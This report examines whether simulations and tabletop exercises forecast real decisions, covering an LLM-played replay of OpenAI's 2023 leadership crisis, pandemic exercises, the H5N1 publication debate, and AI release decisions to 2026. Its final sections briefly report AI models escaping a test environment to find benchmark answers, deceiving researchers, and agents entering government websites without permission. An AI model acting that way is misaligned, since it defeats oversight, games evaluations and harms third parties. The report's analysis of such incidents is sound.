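Models aren't always too aggressive. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), models had to reallocate a company's resources in 13 scenarios, and their most common fault was not being bold enough for the company's situation. The models were mostly small ones, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Nano-9B, and the test measured them against a standard of good management, which real chief executives don't always meet. It would still be a mistake to assume from the nuclear games that models are reckless and adjust a release forecast towards caution. Nobody can know the size or even the direction of the adjustment without comparing models with people on release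 decisions.

Some organisers skip that comparison and ask experts whether the model's play looks realistic. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game about defending the Arctic in which an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The attachés and outside Russia specialists then judged how plausible its behaviour was, as a substitute for having Russian officials play. This can catch obvious nonsense, but it also favours forecasts that experts already believe, which is why Contact Energy ignored a good one.

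### Replaying OpenAI's leadership crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned five days later. *Wargames* (Johnson, Saatchi and colleagues, 2024), from the company Fable Studio, simulated those five days 20 times with language models playing the main people involved. It compares the simulated decisions with what really happened at OpenAI.

Each player's goal was to control OpenAI or end up in the best possible position. Players took turns calling one another, forming alliances and gathering information, and the organisers could add news between rounds. Another model acted as umpire and named a winner. In one run it chose Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for recruiting OpenAI's staff while everyone else fought over who would run OpenAI.

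Altman returned in only four of the 20 runs. Johnson and colleagues take this to illustrate how unlikely his return was. They may be right, but the simulation may also have been wrong. A forecast based on the runs would have given Altman's return a 20% chance. Its Brier score would be (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28, which is worse than the 0.5 for a 50% guess, since lower is better. One event is too little to judge a method on, and with only 20 runs, the simulation's long-run rate of Altman returning could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. But this result is not evidence that models can forecast a company's decisions.

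The choice of umpire also matters because, as in the Vietnam games, whoever judges the moves can largely decide the ending. If the umpire is a model that selects winners by how clever their manoeuvres are, the results may not reflect what forced the board to change its mind.

Even if Altman had returned in all 20 runs, the result would have been hard to interpret. The players drew on their models' general knowledge, and any model trained on news from after November 2023 would have been trained on many accounts of his return, which it might simply have repeated. He returned in only four runs, so the models evidently weren't just repeating the ending, but hindsight can affect a simulation in less obvious ways, for example by showing which people turned out to matter. *Wargames* does not name its models, so nobody can check what their training data could have included. It also gives the crisis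 the wrong date twice, as November 2024 and as September 2023, which makes the timeline that the players received less trustworthy.

Disguising a real case works less well with models than with people. Green's students were unlikely to recognise British Steel behind the name Zenith, but a model may well have read Green's papers, which give the disguised case, the real company and the answer. A model can't remember the outcome of an invented crisis like the one near Taiwan, but there is also no real decision to compare with its forecast. Only decisions that a company has not yet made avoid both problems. AI companies make new release decisions every few months, so a researcher could run the models and publish the forecast before each announcement.

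## What pandemic and biosecurity exercises foresaw and what they missed

COVID-19 provided an unplanned test of how well exercises predict real decisions. Between October 2016 and October 2019, governments and a research centre ran four large pandemic exercises and wrote up the results. COVID-19 followed within months or a few years, and many of the same institutions then had to make such decisions for real.

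The organisers were not trying to forecast those decisions. Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran two of the four, calls its exercises "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. We can still ask what a forecaster could have learned from them, but the evidence comes from a single pandemic, much as Green's 17 Zenith committees all faced a single decision.

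| Exercise | Scenario | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | The seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people | More than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons |
| Clade X, US, May 2018 | A genetically engineered virus that kills 150 million people | Ten prominent people in the roles of US government leaders |
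| Crimson Contagion, US, August 2019 | A bird flu from China, 47 days after the first American case | Staff of 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, among others |
| Event 201, US, October 2019 | A new coronavirus that spreads around the world | Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health |

In Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, most players did their own jobs. Cygnus participants worked from their usual offices where possible, telephoned and emailed one another, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. These two exercises are therefore the better test of whether an institution acts in a real crisis as it did in the exercise.

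Clade X and Event 201 were tabletop exercises held for an audience. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* gives the exercise's purpose as illustrating the decisions that leaders "will need to pursue", which is advice rather than a forecast. Event 201's players formed an advisory board that could only recommend actions, and anyone could watch online, according to the Center's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019).

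### Shortages and unclear authority

Crimson Contagion exposed much of what went wrong in the American response to COVID-19 a few months later. Federal plans put the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge of the response to a pandemic. But HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that the department could not give tasks to other departments and lacked the money to pay for their help. HHS and the emergency-management agency FEMA each sent briefings to the White House, and participants did not know which ones were official. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and the report warned that it could not count on importing them, because other countries would need them too.

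In 2020, hospitals ran short of masks, states bid against one another for supplies, and FEMA took over coordination from HHS in March. The after-action report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American COVID-19 case. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

Cygnus was similarly accurate about Britain. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* found that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the "extreme demands" of a severe pandemic. Some of its warnings had been made before. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* points out that an exercise called Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment and care homes in 2003.

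These are good findings, but most of them describe the country as it was on the day of the exercise. A lawyer could have checked whether HHS had the power to direct other departments, so finding that out did not require an exercise with 87 hospitals. Some problems did appear only when people acted out the plans, and nobody would have found them by reading. In Cygnus, for example, local groups planned from at least three different sets of figures, although all of them came from the same data.

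Knowing about a shortage can also help forecast a decision, because shortages limit officials' options. In early 2020, American health officials told the public not to buy masks, partly to save them for hospitals, and reversed the advice in April. A forecaster who believed Crimson Contagion's finding about masks could have guessed that officials would ration them and need to explain why, even if the exercise's players never made that choice.

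### Decisions that matched and decisions that did not

The next table compares decisions in the exercises with those in the pandemic. It includes Exercise Alice, a smaller British exercise from February 2016 about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus.

| Decision | In the exercise | In the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery in England | The health service suspended it (Cygnus) | The health service postponed most of it in spring 2020 |
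| Patients well enough to leave hospital | Social care would take them (Cygnus) | Hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month |
| People exposed to the virus | Ask them to stay at home (a suggestion in Alice) | England asked them to, and made it a legal duty in September 2020 |
| Schools in England | Official advice was to carry on as normal (Cygnus) | Schools closed to most pupils in March 2020 |
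| Disaster funds for American states | Officials doubted that the law allowed it (Crimson Contagion) | The president declared an emergency on 13 March 2020 |
| Orders for healthy people to stay at home | No British exercise tested this | The UK locked down on 23 March 2020 |

Nobody drew up this list of decisions before the pandemic, and a different selection would make the exercises look better or worse, so it cannot yield a hit rate. In each match, though, a plan or an established practice already existed. When the health service took part in Cygnus, it had a proposal for moving patients out of hospital, and in 2020 it did much the same thing on a large scale. Local responders in the exercise had doubted that social care could provide the support this would require, which was also the main objection to the 2020 decision.

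Even the public statements were similar. During Cygnus, one press line told the public that the UK was "well prepared" for the fictional flu and had robust plans. In early 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared made ministers slower to see the threat. A forecaster could have learned something from the press line about how the institution talks under pressure, but the after-action report treats it only as a communication failure.

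Exercise Alice shows why a match between an exercise and later events can be less impressive than it looks. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Players debated whether isolation should be voluntary or enforced, and whether to house people in hotels, as South Korea had done. Someone suggested that asking people to isolate at home would be the pragmatic solution. England began with voluntary isolation, later enforced it, and from February 2021 put some travellers in hotels. Players who discuss every option will inevitably mention the ones later used, but the option described as pragmatic in Alice was also the one England tried first.

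During Crimson Contagion, officials discussed whether the US president could use the Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster relief, for a natural outbreak. The law's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and there was no precedent, so HHS concluded that the money would probably not be available. Seven months later the president used the Act anyway, and he eventually approved major disaster declarations for every state. With the economy collapsing, he had a much stronger reason to test the limits of the law than officials in an exercise did. Forecasters should probably be wary when players rule out an action on untested legal grounds.

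### Why nobody played a lockdown

The British exercises did not cover the largest decision of the pandemic, which was whether to lock down. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of them, in any of the four nations, had tested lockdowns, compulsory social distancing, mass testing or mass contact tracing.

Cygnus could hardly have produced a lockdown, because it began in the seventh week of the pandemic. The flu was near its peak, and players had to decide how to treat the sick and store the dead. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary at the time, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody asked how to stop the pandemic from getting that far (*Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023*, 2023). Planners assumed that a flu pandemic would spread whatever the government did. Hunt said they had asked the wrong question, although they reached the right conclusions within its "narrow confines".

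In February 2017, four months after Cygnus, ministers at a meeting chaired by the prime minister agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, and to look at "more radical measures" against transmission. The board that was supposed to follow up on Cygnus left both out of its work plan. A forecaster would have had to read the meeting's minutes, not just the plan, to know that ministers had raised these options.

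George Osborne, the former chancellor, told the inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one in 2020. This suggests that the exercises lacked the example of other countries. British ministers saw Wuhan and then northern Italy shut down, with film of overwhelmed hospitals, before they did the same. In Cygnus, neither the Foreign Office nor the international development department took part, and there was no rolling news coverage. Public Health England also reported that players showed no sign of considering the public's reaction in some of their key decisions. If an exercise had started in the first week of the outbreak and included foreign governments, public fear and television coverage, somebody might have proposed a lockdown, though it is much less certain that a minister would have agreed.

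Participants in Event 201 knew about travel restrictions and advised against them. The organisers recommended that countries and transport companies work together to keep travel and trade going. This may have been sound advice, but it would have been a poor forecast, because most countries restricted entry within months.

The scenario was also too pessimistic about vaccines. It ruled out a vaccine in the first year. As reprinted in RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*, it had the pandemic continue until there was a vaccine or until 80 to 90% of the world's population had been exposed. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after China reported the outbreak. Players cannot decide who should get a vaccine first, or whether to make it compulsory, if the scenario does not include one.

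The British government has since tried to close the largest gap. Exercise Pegasus, held on three days in September and October 2025, simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. It covered emergence, containment and mitigation, according to Hansard (2025), the record of Parliament, and a fourth phase, on recovery, was due in the summer of 2026. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on early findings, the government promises to publish the full report in winter 2026. If that report records ministers' decisions at each stage as well as the lessons, it will allow a much better comparison with the next pandemic than Cygnus did with the last one.

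### The decision that a health secretary refused to make

The published after-action report on Cygnus does not include the exercise's most revealing moment. On Hunt's account, officials asked him to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, which they called "population triage". The patients would die, but each needed three or four nurses, who could save more lives elsewhere. Hunt refused and stopped the exercise.

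Public Health England's report, by contrast, describes introducing population-based triage as the exercise's "key policy decision", and criticises players for announcing it without explanation. Elsewhere it says only that players decided to consider the measure. Officials may have gone ahead with a version of it after Hunt refused, or the two accounts may refer to different meetings. Someone who used the report to forecast what a health secretary would do might have predicted the opposite of what Hunt did.

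Hunt's refusal also suggests that an exercise can make a hypothetical choice feel real to somebody who holds the job. Nobody was going to die, and he suspected that the "greatest good for the greatest number" might require him to say yes. He still found the moment traumatic, and worried afterwards that he had let his team down.

The question came up again on 12 February 2020, when ministers played Exercise Nimbus, a tabletop exercise about COVID-19 itself that assumed 840,000 excess deaths in a 16-week wave. Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Matt Hancock, by then health secretary, wanted the final say over who should live and die if hospitals were overwhelmed. Hancock disputes this and said the minutes show he left the decision to clinicians, The London Economic reported. The day after the exercise, the prime minister reshuffled the government,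 and several ministers who had played lost their jobs.

The Nimbus exercise was set on 14 April 2020. By then, Britain had been in lockdown for three weeks. Ministers had twice rehearsed how to ration care, but they had not rehearsed a lockdown. One of their main reasons for imposing it was fear that hospitals would be overwhelmed and care would have to be rationed. The health service never issued the rationing criteria that one group had drawn up.

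Hunt's refusal may therefore have been the best forecast from Cygnus, because it suggested that a minister faced with mass triage would look for almost any way to avoid it. This interpretation benefits from hindsight, and Hunt was no longer health secretary in 2020. Still, the refusal gives organisers a reason to record what players refuse to do, and to let them propose an alternative instead of ending the exercise there.

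### When the scenario decides the result

The death toll in Crimson Contagion's script is weak evidence that the exercise foresaw COVID-19. Its organisers assumed 586,000 American deaths, and the official COVID-19 toll reached that figure in the spring of 2021 but went on to exceed a million. The invented disease was also an influenza for which the government already had antiviral drugs and a partly effective vaccine.

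The script of Dark Winter, an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, largely determined what the players could achieve. Former senator Sam Nunn played a president who had about 12 million doses of vaccine to respond to a smallpox attack on three states. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, 3,000 initial cases lead to 3 million new cases in the third round of further infection. The designers defended the rate by citing winter outbreaks in Europe and the decline in immunity since routine vaccination ended.

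Other researchers thought the assumed transmission rate was too high. Gani and Leach, in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001), estimated that a patient would infect between 3.5 and 6 others. If each patient infected four, the same three rounds would produce 192,000 cases, about a sixteenth as many, and the vaccine might have lasted. In the exercise it ran out, and players had to consider harsh limits on people's movements. Their choices may show what leaders would do in a catastrophe of that size, but the designers had built the catastrophe into the scenario.

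In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference about a pandemic of monkeypox, now called mpox. In the script, terrorists released an engineered strain on 15 May 2022. By coincidence, a real international outbreak came to light that same month, and conspiracy theorists took the exercise as proof of a plot.

Almost everything else in the scenario differed from the real outbreak. NTI's engineered virus killed 270 million people, while the real virus was not engineered and killed well under 1% of people with confirmed infections. Monkeypox was a reasonable choice for a scenario because cases had been rising in Africa for years. Organisations also run so many exercises that some will resemble later events, as the US Navy's games about Japan did.

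### Whether exercises improve the response

The British record suggests that institutions often fail to act on exercises, so forecasters need not worry much that a warning might prevent the decision it predicted. Nobody at the health department took charge of the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, and officials never completed the briefing on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. The board set up after Exercise Cygnus did not meet for a year from November 2018.

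The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that it accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and acted on each. However, The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 were still incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 struck, including work on fitting protective masks and expanding social care.

By 2019, British officials had been receiving similar warnings for 16 years and had left many of them unresolved. That record would have been a better guide to whether the next recommendation on contact tracing would lead to a national system than how keenly the players endorsed the recommendation.

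Research on the benefits of exercises mostly measures their effects on participants and plans. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), by Skryabina and colleagues, reviewed studies from the health sector. Participants generally reported that they knew more and felt more confident after exercises, which also helped to identify gaps in plans. The review found much less evidence about performance in a real emergency.

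*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina et al., 2020) surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises tended to feel better prepared. This is better evidence than a questionnaire handed out at the end of a training day, because the staff had since used what they learned. But the study measured how prepared staff felt, not whether patients did better. Staff who volunteered for exercises may also have been more confident to begin with.

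We can learn little about whether ministers' choices in an exercise predict their real ones from evidence that rehearsal helps emergency staff. A nurse who has practised sorting casualties will do roughly the same task when a bomb goes off, but a minister who has practised closing schools may face a different disease, prime minister and public mood.

### A real panel that reversed itself

Pandemic exercises are about how governments respond to a danger. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, faced something closer to a release decision when it had to judge whether the dangerous knowledge in two bird flu papers should be released.

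In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The research could help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, but it might also show somebody how to make a pandemic virus.

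The board read both papers and unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The government announced the recommendation in December 2011. Scientists with a legitimate need would get the full version privately, the equivalent of a limited release to vetted users.

Over the next three months, officials tried to design a system for sharing the details but ran into export-control and freedom-of-information laws. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu researchers, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The authors revised their papers, and Fouchier made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The government also announced a new policy for overseeing such research and gave the board a classified briefing.

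The board met again at the end of March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. If he was right, the government had steered its advisers much as a control team can steer a wargame.

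A simulated panel given the original papers and one afternoon might well have recommended redaction. That would have correctly predicted the board's advice in December, but not what the journals printed by June. Repeating the exercise twenty times would not have helped, because the panel's materials contained none of what changed the board's mind.

Organisers would have needed at least a second meeting, set some months after the first, to foresee the reversal. Between the two, players acting as the authors could have answered the objections and submitted new drafts. Others could have represented the World Health Organization and countries such as Indonesia, which had supplied virus samples and expected to share in the results. Someone would also have had to play the government, which after the first recommendation had a public controversy to end and a new oversight policy to offer.

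Most importantly, the exercise needed a player responsible for making redaction work. The board had chosen an option that depended on a system nobody had built, and when officials could not build it, the remaining choice was much closer to publishing everything or nothing. Even with such a player, the forecast for Fouchier's paper would have been uncertain, since four changed votes would have produced a majority against publishing it in full. A panel that votes to give an AI model only to vetted users should face the same test, with a player who has to say who will do the vetting, under what law, and what the company will do if nobody can.

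## What AI companies have decided about dangerous capabilities

Unlike the bird flu board, which only gave advice, an AI company has to act on its decision. The public record of such decisions is short and begins in 2019. The count below places each decision under one of the five release options, based on what the company did on the day it announced its choice. Nearly every model has some filters, so "release with added safeguards" refers only to safeguards the company added because of a particular dangerous capability.

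### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a much smaller version. It had no safety framework and no evidence that anyone had misused such a model. Many academics accused it of exaggerating the danger. By August, two graduate students had built and published their own copy, and in November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the worry "highly reasonable" for its time.

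OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November. A tabletop panel that voted in February to withhold the model would have matched OpenAI's decision for nine months, but would have been counted as wrong if judged in December.

In May 2024, GPT-4o was the first major test of OpenAI's safety framework. The Washington Post reported in July that the safety team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. It also reported that leaders had already set the launch date and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had rated the model medium risk, a level at which its framework allowed release, and launched it the day before Google's annual developer conference.

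The rating may well have been right. But a panel that plays OpenAI's leaders in this case needs a dossier that includes both the test results and the fact that tired people delivered them days before an announced launch.

### When a company cannot rule out a threshold

In 2025, two companies faced nearly the same problem within two months. In May, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for stronger safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution and released the model to the public.

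OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as if it had reached the "High" threshold, added safeguards and released it to paying subscribers.

In both cases the written framework seems to have worked as intended, and a panel that applied it carefully would probably have predicted the decision. Safeguards let both companies launch on time instead of waiting for better tests to settle whether their models were dangerous. Any company with safeguards ready would find this option attractive.

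xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different course that same July. It released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without the system card that its main competitors usually publish. A system card is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public, and it published a short card about six weeks later. At the time of the launch xAI had only a draft safety framework. Outsiders could not tell what evidence xAI's leaders had seen, so nobody could have built a fair exercise around the decision, although "full release" would have been an easy guess.

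### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented decision is Anthropic's choice in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a section on how the company made that decision.

Early in training, Anthropic expected the model to be unusually capable. The company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that these skills would help attackers as well as defenders if anyone could use them, so it gave the model to a small number of organisations for defensive work.

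Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy, its safety framework, has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from the dangers the policy does cover remained low. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

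So a panel that only read the test results and applied the policy correctly would have wrongly forecast a general release with safeguards against biological misuse. To forecast the actual decision, it would also have had to consider what else Anthropic's leaders cared about. This is a reason to use role-play rather than simply read the rules, as long as the role brief doesn't give the answer away.

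Anthropic also gave up less by holding the model back than it might seem. It reported in a separate risk assessment that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, so the company was getting much of the benefit while outsiders waited. It also still had Claude Opus 4.6 to sell. The limited release may also have been good publicity, since warning that a model is too capable to sell is a strong advertisement for its ability.

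### How the rules moved

An organiser who wants to give players Anthropic's safety framework has to choose a version, because the policy changed substantially in February 2026, the same month staff began using Mythos Preview. Older versions required the company to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level", so its reports concentrated on whether tests could show that a model had or had not crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to address that question, but it puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic may spend less effort on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place.

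The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's current promise to delay a model depends partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's requirements have also depended partly on competitors since April 2025, but OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and announce publicly that it is relaxing its requirements before it does so. Under both policies, the same test results can lead to different decisions depending on what other companies have done.

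Companies also change their rules close to a launch. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard that the model was about to trigger. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but critics thought the company was changing a requirement it was about to miss.

A policy's wording leaves room for judgement even when nobody changes it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" expert-backed teams to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concedes in the system card that, on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, because they make such teams generally more productive. It says that this reading misses the risks the policy is about, and that it will probably revise the text. Anthropic's interpretation is sensible,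 but conscientious outsiders reading the policy might conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and forecast a much stricter decision than Anthropic made.

What counts as a "release" is open to dispute. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The critical LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that the company should have published one weeks earlier, when its launch partners first got access, and points out that Anthropic never defines a public release. Anyone who scores forecasts of limited releases will also have to decide what counts as a public release.

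### When the government steps in

By June 2026, Anthropic had found a way to offer a model of this class to everybody. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it sold Claude Fable 5 as a separate option with additional safeguards. Mythos 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but fewer restrictions, went to a narrower group.

Then another company told the Trump administration that it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

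The letter did not bar American customers from using the models, but Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The company called the order a misunderstanding and described the reported weaknesses as minor and also found in other companies' models.

Very little in the government's past conduct pointed to this order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 law as the likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had used this power fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly. The administration had also spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI companies. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order, so a forecaster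 could not have followed it through the usual channels either.

In late June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. By 1 July, the former users of both models had access again. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised to show the government its future models before release. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company relied on federal contracts and had just filed for a stock market listing, which an open fight with the government could have spoiled.

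Anthropic decided to release Fable with added safeguards and, if the official's account is right, to keep selling it when the government asked for a pause. The withdrawal cannot count as Anthropic's release decision because the company did not choose it.

OpenAI received a similar request two weeks later and agreed to it. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

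OpenAI's own rules would not have required such a narrow launch. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but never completed one, so it stayed below the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI had also prepared what it called its most extensive safeguards so far. The company said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Information reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff the limits were the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

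Altman had just watched a rival refuse a request and lose two products, so his reasoning makes sense. The model, its test results and the framework were the same on 10 June and 20 June, but a panel playing OpenAI's leaders on the first date would not have known what happened to the rival and might have refused. A panel playing them on the second date would have had a very good reason to agree.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

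Open weights are a harder case because a company can't take back a model's weights, the files needed to run it, once it has published them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has made two decisions about publishing weights in quick succession.

In July 2026, testers from the British and American governments examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with attacks without refusing and that its safeguards did not stop it. The testers published their findings on 23 July. Moonshot published the weights four days later, according to Forkast. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%. One defence of the release is that better tools for attackers already existed, since leading American models averaged about 76% on the same test, but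 those models are closed.

Three months later, Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the exercises it used for further training. The company said it did not want its open models to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

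Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the cuts, but instead falls just short of it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim and suggests that a company may judge what is safe to release by what its rivals have already released. "Release with added safeguards" is the right label for the decision, but it makes the decision sound safer than it was, because the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did.

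In the meantime, the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools in the week before the launch, too late to explain the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal more training, so the company must have chosen what to leave out well before October.

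Simulated review panels vote on a finished model, but Moonshot made its most important safety decision earlier, when it chose what to train the model on. By launch day, a panel would have had far fewer options.

### The model that OpenAI dropped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, and OpenAI's researchers worried that it would do things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

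OpenAI was under heavy public pressure when it postponed the release. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission, and it had paused the training of its most advanced models a week earlier. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) links the decision to the fierce criticism that followed the disclosures. OpenAI still had a new product to sell, though, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month.

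*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, but Gangwar, following the Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model's stricter safeguards against hacking may get in the way of some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A panel that forecast "withhold" would be right if the question was about GPT-6.1 Astra itself, but wrong if the question was whether customers would get a better Astra, since they waited only seven weeks. The count below follows OpenAI's public description and treats the decision as a delay.

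### Twelve decisions and their base rates

| Model and date | Evidence before the company | Who decided | Reported pressures | Option on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fluent text; no known misuse | OpenAI | Fear of misuse | Withholding |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week of catastrophic-risk tests; medium rating | OpenAI's leadership | Fixed launch date; rival's conference | Full release |
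| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out a biological threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Competition | Added safeguards |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unpublished at launch | xAI | Competition | Full release |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of a biological threshold | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from its safety group | Competition | Added safeguards |
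| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major software | Anthropic | Risk of aiding attackers | Limited release |
| Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | Same capabilities as Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Government request to pause | Added safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Strong hacking skills, below "Critical" | OpenAI, at the government's request | Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier | Limited release |
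| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Testers found that safeguards failed | Moonshot | Accusations from the White House | Full release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised actions in tests | OpenAI | Public criticism; White House meeting | Delay |
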